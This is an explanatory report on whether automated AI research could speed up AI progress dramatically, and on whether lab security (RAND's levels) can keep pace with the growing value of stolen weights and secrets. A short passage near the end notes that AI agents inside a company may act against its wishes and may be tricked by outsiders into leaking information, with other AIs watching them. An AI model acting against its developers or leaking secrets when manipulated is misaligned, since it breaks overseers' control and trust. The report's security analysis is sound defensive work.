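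Ord shows that a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in a finite time, is much harder to reach when progress comes in rounds. Suppose software quality squares itself every six months, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in two years. This eventually outruns any exponential, but software quality is still finite on any given date because only a finite number of rounds has taken place. However much each round adds, there can be no singularity unless the rounds keep getting shorter, with no lower limit on their length.

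For a singularity, the rounds also have to shorten quickly enough. If successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is never a singularity. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per round would be enough for a singularity. In the continuous equation, an *r* above 1 always leads to a singularity. With the same *r* but rounds of fixed length, growth is faster than exponential but always finite.

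The difference also matters well before software gets anywhere near infinitely good. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software would be about 1,900 times as good after 18 months and infinitely good after 19. Suppose instead that the company can put a better AI to work only every three months, and that the first round gains as much as three months at today's pace. With the same exponents, software would be about 80 times as good after 18 months and 2,400 times as good after two years. Progress would become ten times as fast after about two and a half years instead of one and a half.

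Ord thinks each round of AI improvement very probably has a minimum length. If each round improved software by a constant proportion, progress would accelerate while the rounds got shorter, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate. For example, if each round doubled software quality and the rounds shrank from six months to one month, progress would become six times as fast and then stop accelerating. A 25-fold speed-up would need rounds of about a week. Progress would slow down as software approached its limits.

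But Ord's result is not especially reassuring about safety. As he points out, a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year without any singularity. A company could also make more progress in each round instead of shortening the rounds. The generation time limits how suddenly progress can take off, but progress can still be very rapid when the generation time is fairly long.

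### Feedback through chips and money

So far, we have assumed a fixed supply of chips. AI can also help design better chips, and the revenue it earns can pay for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Acceleration is even more likely if all three loops operate together.

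The loops can together accelerate progress even if none of them could do so alone, because their strengths add up. Suppose each doubling of software quality leads, through AI research labour, to only 0.8 of a further doubling. With that loop alone, progress would fade. If better AI also brought in enough money and chips to add another 0.3 of a doubling, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

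*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out this condition for a whole economy, including software research, hardware research and ordinary production. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and growth reaches a singularity within six years.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers, explains that AI automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of goods and services, because past returns to hardware research have been unusually high.

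The 13% figure is less alarming than it sounds. It is based on the assumption that the tasks only people can do never hold up the rest. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, though they find that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them. Growth only begins to accelerate at 13%, and an economy just past that point might take many decades to reach extreme growth. Reaching 13% would also require AI to do that share of the tasks in factories and hospitals.

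These slower loops matter most if the software loop is slightly too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. Progress might then slow for a few years after AI takes over the research, and accelerate again when the new chips arrive.

### How strong is the feedback today?

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the software loop before AI does all the research. They use the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that speeds up without any more people or chips. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

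return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1.

The first quantity is similar to *r*, but it counts chips as well as people as research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. The third is about 6.5, which means that a 1% increase in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had almost no direct evidence about the second quantity, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, a model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive.

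For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, as they reported in March, each point raises productivity by about 9%. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6, well short of 1.

The later staff reports suggest a stronger loop. The productivity gain that staff reported rose from 4 times in March to 12 times in autumn. Models had been gaining roughly a point a month. If they gained seven points in that time, productivity grew by about 16% per point, which is around the threshold. But these are gains in labour, and under Greenblatt's formula research as a whole would gain only about 9% per point. The same correction lowers the March figure from 9% to 5%. So the loop may have nearly doubled in strength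 within a year and still be at little more than half the threshold. Chan and colleagues also think that newer systems are approaching the threshold but have not reached it.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding AIs grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing fivefold a year while software efficiency still triples, the return to research falls to 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 23% per point. Writing for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call these figures a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

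Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay that way. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, the whole run becomes just under twice as efficient, and further gains in that process barely help. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and least with designing new kinds of model. Progress could therefore accelerate sharply and then stall until AI learned to improve the remaining parts of the work.

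A single measurement above 1 would therefore be some evidence of a coming explosion, but it could not confirm one. Ord similarly argues, on mathematical grounds, that data from a short period cannot settle whether growth runs away, because that depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, progress would be accelerating, but that pattern would never lead to a singularity. Ord suggests that leading companies might have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

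## Which assumptions change the projections most?

The size of the speed-up depends most on the growth equation's assumption that more research labour always brings faster progress, even if a company never buys another chip. With 900 times the labour, research could be about 300 times as fast if AI labour can readily replace chips, but the extra labour might barely speed it up if it can't. The only estimates from company records support both answers. The date when AI takes over research depends more on other assumptions, such as how quickly AI learns new tasks and how fast discoveries get harder to find.

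### How far can labour replace chips?

A company could test a new training method by running 20 large experiments. With more researchers, it might instead work out which five would be most informative and run only those, at a smaller size. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually holds research back.

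The standard formula assumes that σ is the same at every scale:

*R* = (γ × *C*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *R* is research output, *C* is research compute and *L* is research labour, all relative to today, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *C*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ), the form of Greenblatt's equation.

Suppose the weights are equal and compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. *R* therefore approaches 0.5^(−1), or 2, so even unlimited labour only doubles the speed of research. If σ is 0.8, then ρ is −0.25 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−4), or 16.

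| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 8× | 16× |
| 0.87 | 2.9× | 13× | 100× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 30× | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 300× | No ceiling |

Small differences in σ greatly change the ceiling on the progress multiplier. With equal weights, a multiplier of 5 is possible only if σ is above 0.70, and a multiplier of 25 only if it is above 0.82. METR's Thomas Kwa reports that the AI Futures Model uses a ρ of −0.15, which is equivalent to a σ of 0.87. These ceilings would be lower if researchers duplicated each other's work. For example, a λ of 0.6 would reduce the ceiling of 16 to about 5.

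The ceiling also depends on the weight given to labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a third is also the right weight for labour, the ceiling at a σ of 0.8 is 5 instead of 16.

It is hard to infer the ceiling from the first effects of extra labour. In their simulation for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assume that 900 times the labour makes software progress about 8 times as fast. A σ of 0.8 with equal weights fits that figure, but their own assumption, a σ of 1 with a small labour exponent of 0.3, gives nearly the same result. If labour grew another 900-fold, software progress would be 14 times as fast as today with a σ of 0.8, and nearly 60 times as fast with a σ of 1.

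### Two answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how companies responded to prices. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with wages and the rental price of chips.

Their first version treats compute as the input to research and gives a σ of 2.58. Their second version replaces compute with the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

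A simplified example shows how the same records can make chips and people look like either substitutes or complements. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company ends up with 100 times as many chips per employee. Chips and people look like substitutes, because the company responded strongly to the price. But suppose its largest training run has also become 100 times bigger. An experiment of that size now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the company still runs as many of them per employee as before. Chips and people now look like complements, because the company has not replaced expensive experiments with people.

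Whitfill and Wu got broadly similar results when they restricted the sample or changed the measures. The second version always gave a σ close to zero or below it. The first version usually gave a σ well above 1, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, and a σ below 1 implies a ceiling.

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which the companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. If the true ratio was constant, assuming the wrong value would not affect either estimate of σ. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could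 be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. The second estimate's equation also has training compute on both sides, so its very close fit to the data is weak evidence that it is right.

The value of σ also determines whether acceleration can last. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, acceleration can last if λ exceeds β, as in the simple growth equation. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With a λ of 0.6, a β of 0.4 and equal weights, returns to research effort would drop from 1.5 to 0.75, and progress would fade. If σ is below 1, acceleration cannot continue indefinitely unless discoveries get easier to find, a condition they consider fairly implausible. A large temporary speed-up could still occur below the ceiling.

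### Do useful experiments have to grow?

The disagreement is mostly about whether experiments must get bigger as the largest training runs do. Chan and colleagues consider this unresolved. A small experiment may reveal little about what works in a model thousands of times larger, but researchers already predict some results of large runs from very small ones.

More efficient software does not solve the problem by itself, because it improves experiments and full training runs equally. Better prediction from small experiments would help. If AI researchers could learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size, the company could run ten times as many on the same chips.

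Davidson and Houlden give two reasons to doubt that large experiments are a hard limit. First, companies' compute grew, but so did the frontier runs, so companies could not run more near-frontier experiments. Yet software kept improving. If labour were useless without more of these experiments, hiring would have achieved nothing, and progress should have slowed as discoveries got harder. Second, large experiments matter much less for improvements made after pretraining. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, add that AI could shift research towards methods that need less compute, or find some improvements without running experiments at all.

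The first argument is a good reason to doubt that σ is close to zero, but it relies on the same undisclosed ratio as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. If companies have been giving a growing share of their compute to research, the number of large experiments did rise, and that may be why software kept improving.

In a thought experiment, Chan and colleagues also suggest that far more researchers could speed up AI progress substantially, since having ten times fewer would probably slow it dramatically. But these effects need not be symmetrical. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, a tenth of the labour would make research 5.5 times slower, while ten times the labour would make it only 1.8 times faster.

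The recent acceleration at Anthropic provides some better evidence. METR's assessment implies a progress multiplier of 1.9 to 2.3. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weights, even unlimited labour could not raise the multiplier above 2. So unless Anthropic has nearly exhausted the gains from more labour, either σ is higher than 0.5 or labour has more than half the weight. This inference depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused, and it does not show that σ is close to 0.82. With research compute fixed, a multiplier of 5 therefore seems much easier to defend than one of 25.

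Scarce compute could also limit progress because some improvements only work well in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought says that if software improved half as fast with fixed training compute, the returns to research effort would halve, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2 already includes a reduction of nearly half for this reason, so halving it again would count the effect twice.

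### The time it takes to train a model

Training runs of three months or more also delay each improvement. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the size of this effect. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. The pace then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

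The delay from retraining is smaller if companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. It is much larger if full automation arrives suddenly, while software is improving ten times as fast as today and a training run still takes 100 days. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, software becomes infinitely good after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it, or 10 months if runs start at 30 days. Infinity is not a realistic endpoint, but the comparison suggests that retraining could make an explosion take two or three times as long.

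Companies can also work around the delay by improving an existing model after pretraining or making it cheaper to run, neither of which requires pretraining a new model. When Davidson and Houlden added gradually shortening training runs to their main simulation, their probabilities of a large explosion changed by at most two percentage points. Training time therefore matters most for the fastest scenarios, in which years of progress take a few months.

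### Limits on parallel work

Even with enough chips, a million AI researchers might not find a million useful things to do at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models leave this out. In Trammell's example, a robot factory could not double its productivity within ten minutes, however many engineers it hired. Someone has to find and test an improvement before anyone can build on it.

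Many steps in an AI training run must wait for earlier ones, and more chips do not make those steps faster. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems should be better at this than people in some ways, since a new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work. The projections therefore depend on how fast that technology improves. In the growth equation with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, if every doubling of software also doubles the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, the pace of progress doubles after five doublings of software. If the usable number grows by only 0.8 of a doubling each time, doubling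 the pace takes 12.5 doublings of software. At two-thirds of a doubling, progress is fast but never accelerates, and below that it slows down.

Historical data can't show where this limit is, because companies have usually had too few researchers to reach it. Trammell says the question has barely been studied.

Making researchers think faster speeds up software progress more than increasing their number by the same factor. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. Extra researchers duplicate some work, but a faster researcher can finish one step and use the result in the next. At a factor of 900, the speed-up would be about 8-fold with more researchers and 30-fold with faster ones. Forecasts that count only total labour leave out this difference.

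### Data

Much of the progress in software has come from better data, and it isn't obvious that AI can keep improving data at the same rate. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can also learn from their own attempts when a program can check the answers. This works well for mathematics and coding, and it should work for much of AI research. It may work less well in biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and expensive experiment.

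Forethought identifies two problems that would remain even for AI research. First, companies currently improve their data by drawing on human expertise, for example by paying specialists to demonstrate difficult tasks. Once AI is better than the specialists, it has to create better examples itself. Second, today's models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of explanations of them and programs that use them. An AI that invented a replacement for the transformer would have no such material to learn from, so it might be worse at using its own invention than the old design.

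Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without preventing acceleration. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months, and poor data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, each still faster than the one before. This argument works only if the percentage delay stays about the same. If good data became much harder to produce the further AI moved beyond human knowledge, the later steps could take longer than the earlier ones. But Forethought notes that data quality has already come close to the best human level in many areas, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

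In Patel and Han's small training runs, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the measured efficiency gains, counted in doublings. As a rough estimate from that share, the progress multiplier would be about 9 if data kept improving only at the human pace while everything else improved 25 times as fast. It would be 2.4 if everything else improved 5 times as fast.

### Tasks that resist automation

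Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on research in any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. The third factor can matter just as much as the first two, which most forecasts concentrate on.

In Kwa's model, which allows no substitution between tasks, 90% automation makes research labour ten times as productive. The AI Futures Model allows slight substitution, with an elasticity of a third, so AI might run more tests to compensate for a shortage of human judgement about which test to run. If AI could do unlimited work on the automated tasks, this substitution would raise the productivity gain from 10-fold to 32-fold. Under Greenblatt's formula, the progress multiplier would rise from 3.5 to 6.7.

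Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate, or on how much those tasks would limit progress. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation could offset that limit, but nobody knows whether automation will be that fast. If the last few tasks to be automated include deciding what to work on, they could limit progress far more than their share of researchers' time suggests.

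In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say they do not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming. That seems right for each bottleneck individually. But several moderate bottlenecks could together greatly reduce the speed-up, and forecasters who test them one at a time will miss this.

### Comparing the assumptions

The table compares these assumptions with the main ones from earlier forecasts. The peak multipliers come from Davidson and Houlden's rule, with a starting speed-up of 8 and their middle values for everything not listed in the row.

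| Assumption | Range | Effect on the projections | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and research compute | About 0 to 2.6 | 900 times the labour speeds up research 300-fold or not at all | Records of four companies, with opposite answers |
| Exponent on labour when the elasticity is 1 | 0.1 to 0.55 | Multiplier at 99% automation is between 1.6 and 13, but the date changes little | Mostly judgement, because spending shares are undisclosed |
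| Initial speed-up from full automation | 2 to 32 | Doubling it makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast | Small surveys and simple formulas |
| Returns to research effort at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | Peak multiplier is between 8 and about 100 | Historical data with poor measures of labour |
| Room for software to improve | 10^6-fold to 10^16-fold | Peak multiplier barely changes if returns start at 1.2, but ranges from about 40 to over 400 if they start at 3.6 | Judgement |
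| Length of training runs at full automation | 30 to 100 days | Explosion takes two to three times as long, or 20% longer if runs shorten gradually | Current run lengths, but not how far they can shrink |
| Limit on useful parallel work | No published estimate | Could turn acceleration into steady growth | None |
| Pace of improvement in data | Human pace to full AI pace | Multiplier of 25 could fall to 9 | Small training runs |
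| Elasticity between research tasks | 0 to one-third | Multiplier at 90% automation is between 3.5 and 6.7 | Judgement |
| How fast discoveries get harder (β) | 0.3 to 1 | 99% automation moves from 2032 to about 2034 if β is 0.9 | Historical data |
| Whether growth in time horizon speeds up | Steady to faster than exponential | Automated coder arrives anywhere from 2028 to 2049 | METR's measurements, which fit several curves |
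| Coding uplift in August 2026 | 1.2 to 4 | Automated coder arrives between September 2027 and May 2029 | A trial and staff surveys |

Some assumptions make a large difference only in combination. The room left for software to improve hardly affects the peak unless returns to research effort start high. In Kwa's model, 99% automation comes after 2036 only if both discoveries get harder quickly and each step of automation needs an unusually large gain in effective compute.

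### What laboratories could disclose

Companies already have records that would help settle the dispute over compute. The most useful would show how large their experiments were each year and which ones led to improvements in the final models. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would be closer to the truth if the useful experiments stayed small while the largest training runs grew 100-fold, and their second would be closer if those experiments grew in proportion to the training runs.

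A breakdown of research spending would help too, especially the share spent on running AI researchers, for which no data are available. Cunningham and colleagues also want figures for the training compute of models released since 2024, efficiency gains measured at several scales, and spending on data. Together these would narrow the estimates of labour's weight and of the returns to research effort.

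One of the cheaper proposals is to ask managers how much faster research would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help estimate the weights on staff and compute, but not σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. With equal weights, doubling the staff speeds up research 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if it is 1, and 1.47-fold if it is 2.58, and these differences are too small for managers to tell apart. A better test would give randomly chosen teams 100 times as much AI labour but the same number of chips for experiments. Their research should then go about 2 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 5 times if it is 0.8, and 10 times if it is 1.

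The assumptions that rest entirely on judgement are harder to test. No company can measure how far software is from its limits, or how well an AI would learn from data that is better than any human could produce. The limit on parallel work can be tested, though. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises. Outside researchers could run these tests without a laboratory's help, although large groups of agents would be expensive.

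## Can security keep up with what there is to steal?

The evidence supports a progress multiplier of 5 better than one of 25, but even 5 would probably be too fast for a laboratory's security unless the company had strengthened it beforehand. The AI 2027 security forecast allows 12 months for a company that can resist criminal hackers to become able to resist the most capable states. At a multiplier of 5, the company would make as much software progress in that time as humans alone would make in five years. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be at about the start of that transition.

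### What a thief gains

Training a leading model takes billions of dollars, specialist staff and enormous numbers of chips. But the result is a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that a thief could also run it without the developer's safeguards.

Stealing a model that can do AI research gives the thief help with building the next model as well as a product to sell, and a larger multiplier makes that help more valuable. Suppose a laboratory with no research AI of its own steals one and has as many chips as the victim. Over a year, the stolen AI would add six months of software progress at a multiplier of 1.5, four years at 5 and 24 years at 25. A real thief would probably gain less, because it would already have some AI and might have fewer chips. That potential gain is why *Helping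 the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, treats models that companies keep for internal use, including any they build to automate AI research, as the greatest concern.

A thief might instead take algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods a laboratory uses to train its models. Stealing these doesn't give the thief a working model. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that some secrets are worth more than any single model because the thief can use them in every later model. Using them takes chips, data and good engineers, so the same secret is worth much more to some thieves than to others.

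Faster progress also makes stolen secrets go out of date sooner. A training method that would stay ahead for two years at the human-only pace would stay ahead for about five months at a multiplier of 5 and about one month at 25. A single theft would therefore lose its value quickly, and a spy who could pass on new secrets every month would matter more.

### RAND's five levels

RAND introduced its security scale in 2024. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to stop. The figures are for a single operation.

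| Level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
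| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Disgruntled employees have far less money and expertise than the other attackers at SL3, but they already have access. RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year. There are only a few leading AI companies, so one that stopped at SL3 would be unlikely to escape these states' attention.

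Even SL5 does not guarantee that a model is safe from theft. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can likely stop its attackers, but SL5 only as one that could plausibly be claimed to stop most of them. In 2024, SecurityWeek quoted RAND's judgement that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". A model that only does research inside the company may be easier to isolate, and stealing that model would do the most to speed up a rival.

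*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, rates security for weights and secrets separately. To reach a given security level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping that level's attackers from stealing a frontier model within two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of losing no more than one of the ten most useful kilobytes of information from the past month.

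### Why secrets are harder to guard

Dean expected the weights of a leading model to take up 10 terabytes by April 2027. Copying that much in two months requires a steady 15 megabits a second, about as much as one high-quality video stream. A company can watch for such transfers and restrict outgoing connections from its data centres, which Dean considers the main step in getting weights to SL3.

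Dean says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the figures compared, one kilobyte a month and two terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. A kilobyte is about 170 words, so an employee could memorise it. Around 1,000 people at the leading American company had fairly broad access to such secrets at the end of 2024, and Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some of the secrets.

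Better data centres would not solve this, according to RAND's later report, which draws on the views of 20 experts. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, as RAND expects from SL2 upwards, but its secrets are also in code on laptops, in documents and messages, and in people's heads. The Cipher Brief reports, for example, that somebody broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and saw details of its designs.

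Even very valuable secrets can be easy to steal. The transformer's attention mechanism, for example, is simple enough that someone could have given it away in a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, and the experts worried most about those that rely on people, such as bribery, planted job candidates and careless talk at conferences. They thought even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords or former employees.

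The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that nobody has all of it. At SL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward for researchers who need to combine ideas from several areas. Other SL5 measures in the report include isolated buildings, on-site living quarters and limits on travel. The SL4 measures already rule out AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. Internal assistants are also a risk, because one that can read the whole codebase might reveal a secret to somebody without permission to see it. Some tools that speed up research therefore also make its results harder to protect.

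The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures were necessary against states and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. The progress lost to these measures also rises with the multiplier, since a month's interruption to research loses five months of progress at the human-only pace when the multiplier is 5, and 25 months when it is 25.

### How long hardening takes

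Dean estimates that raising the protection of model weights from SL3 to SL5 would take 12 months if the American government made it a top priority. The estimate is based partly on two polls of people at AI security workshops.

At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought that no company would bring its weights to SL5 without government help and either a legal requirement or strong legal incentives. Six thought that a government programme with more than $100 billion could bring a whole AI development effort to SL5 in under six months, and 15 disagreed.

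About ten people took the other poll online in January 2025. For one question, they had to suppose that the American government had discovered that China had stolen an AI with a perfect score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems. The group gave a 32.8% chance that the government would intervene urgently and bring security to SL5 within six months. Dean based an estimate of 12 months on that answer.

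The step is reasonable if success is equally likely in every month, since a 32.8% chance within six months would then imply a 50% chance within ten and a half. But that assumption is unlikely to hold, because nobody can finish a secure building in the first month. The question also combines whether the government would act with how long the work would take. And the answers of ten people who chose to attend a session on AI security are weak evidence for a number that matters so much to the scenario.

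Other estimates are mostly longer. Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, said in her talk *Security* that the group aimed to make SL5 available as an option for American laboratories within three years. She thought the work needed to happen in one or two. She also described obstacles that money alone would not remove. Many technical staff are not American citizens, and government security clearances take too long for the industry. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. RAND's 2026 report gives no total, but warns that the buildings and staff vetting could take years to arrange.

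### A year of security work, and the research done meanwhile

The table shows how many months of software progress, at the human-only pace, a company would make while it strengthened its security.

| Time from SL3 to SL5 | Multiplier of 1.5 | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 | 30 | 150 |
| 12 months (Dean) | 18 | 60 | 300 |
| 3 years | 54 | 180 | 900 |
| 5 years | 90 | 300 | 1,500 |

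At a multiplier of 1.5, security work that takes 12 months is slow but manageable. The company's methods would be a year and a half better by the end, and the people planning the defences could have roughly foreseen what they would have to protect. At a multiplier of 5, they would have to plan for systems five years more advanced. At 25, the systems would be 25 years more advanced, and nobody could plan for them with much confidence.

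These figures assume that the multiplier stays constant and that the work takes equally long at every speed. A constant multiplier is doubtful for the larger figures. Even a single year at 25 times the recent pace is unlikely in Forethought's simulation, and the 900 and 1,500 months may well exceed the software progress that is still possible. The comparison also leaves out growth in chips. It measures progress rather than harm, and five years of progress need not make a theft five times as damaging as one year would.

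In AI 2027, the multiplier rises during the 12 months. Dean puts it at 2 in December 2026, 5 in April 2027, 25 in August and 1,000 in December. If it grows exponentially between those dates, the year contains about 93 years of progress at the human-only pace, with only about five of them in the first eight months. So the work's end date matters far more than its start date. A company that finished four months early would have its best defences in place before nearly all of that progress, while one that finished a month late would leave decades of progress exposed.

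On the earlier projections, Anthropic's multiplier would reach 5 in about June 2027 or January 2029, depending on how much of its recent acceleration AI caused. Twelve months of work starting now would end six months after the earlier date and about a year before the later one. A three-year effort would end after both dates.

### Can automation help the defenders?

As AI does more of the research, a company can also share its secrets with fewer people. Dean expects about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have access to important secrets at the end of 2026, then 300 by April 2027, 200 by August and 100 by December. Dean assumes that between 0.5% and 1% of them are spies or are being coerced, roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. That gives 20 compromised people at the peak and none after the cuts.

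Zero spies is an optimistic figure. In the January poll, respondents gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government had selected the group to avoid this. If everyone in the group is equally likely to be compromised, the chance for 100 people is still 30%. Getting it down to 5% would mean sharing the secrets with only about 14 people. Dean thinks that even one spy among 200 would make SL5 for secrets almost impossible. The forecast is also inconsistent about when the company reaches that level, giving December 2027 in its data and 2028 in its text.

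A company that replaces researchers with AI agents also gives those agents access to its information. At OpenAI, agents already work more hours than people. Thiergart argues that companies should treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat, because the systems may act against the company's wishes. An outsider might also trick an agent into giving information away. Cutting the staff to 100 would remove most of the people a foreign state could bribe, but the company would then have a much larger number of agents to watch. Dean expects other AIs to do much of the watching.

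AI can speed up at least the software part of the security work. Suppose construction and vetting take four of the 12 months and AI cannot shorten them, but it speeds up the rest as much as it speeds up research. At a multiplier of 5, the work takes 5.6 months, during which the company makes the progress that humans alone would make in 28 months, instead of 60. At 25, the work takes 4.3 months and the company makes 108 months of such progress instead of 300. This helps a great deal, but attackers would have better AI too, and the gap still grows with the multiplier because construction and vetting take as long as before.

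### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that neither company fully met SL3. The ynet article *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

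AI Futures Project had reached a similar view in August. It is unclear where AI agents belong on a scale that describes human attackers, but the forecasters thought neither of the two companies deserved an SL3 rating because neither was yet secure against such agents. They added that the companies might do better if only the security of their model weights were considered.

Dean had expected the leading company to be slightly above SL3 for weights and between SL2 and SL3 for secrets by now, which is not far off. The next step in the forecast looks harder to achieve. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If both assessments are about right, the companies have gained less than one level in a year and a half, but Dean expects them to gain two in the next year.

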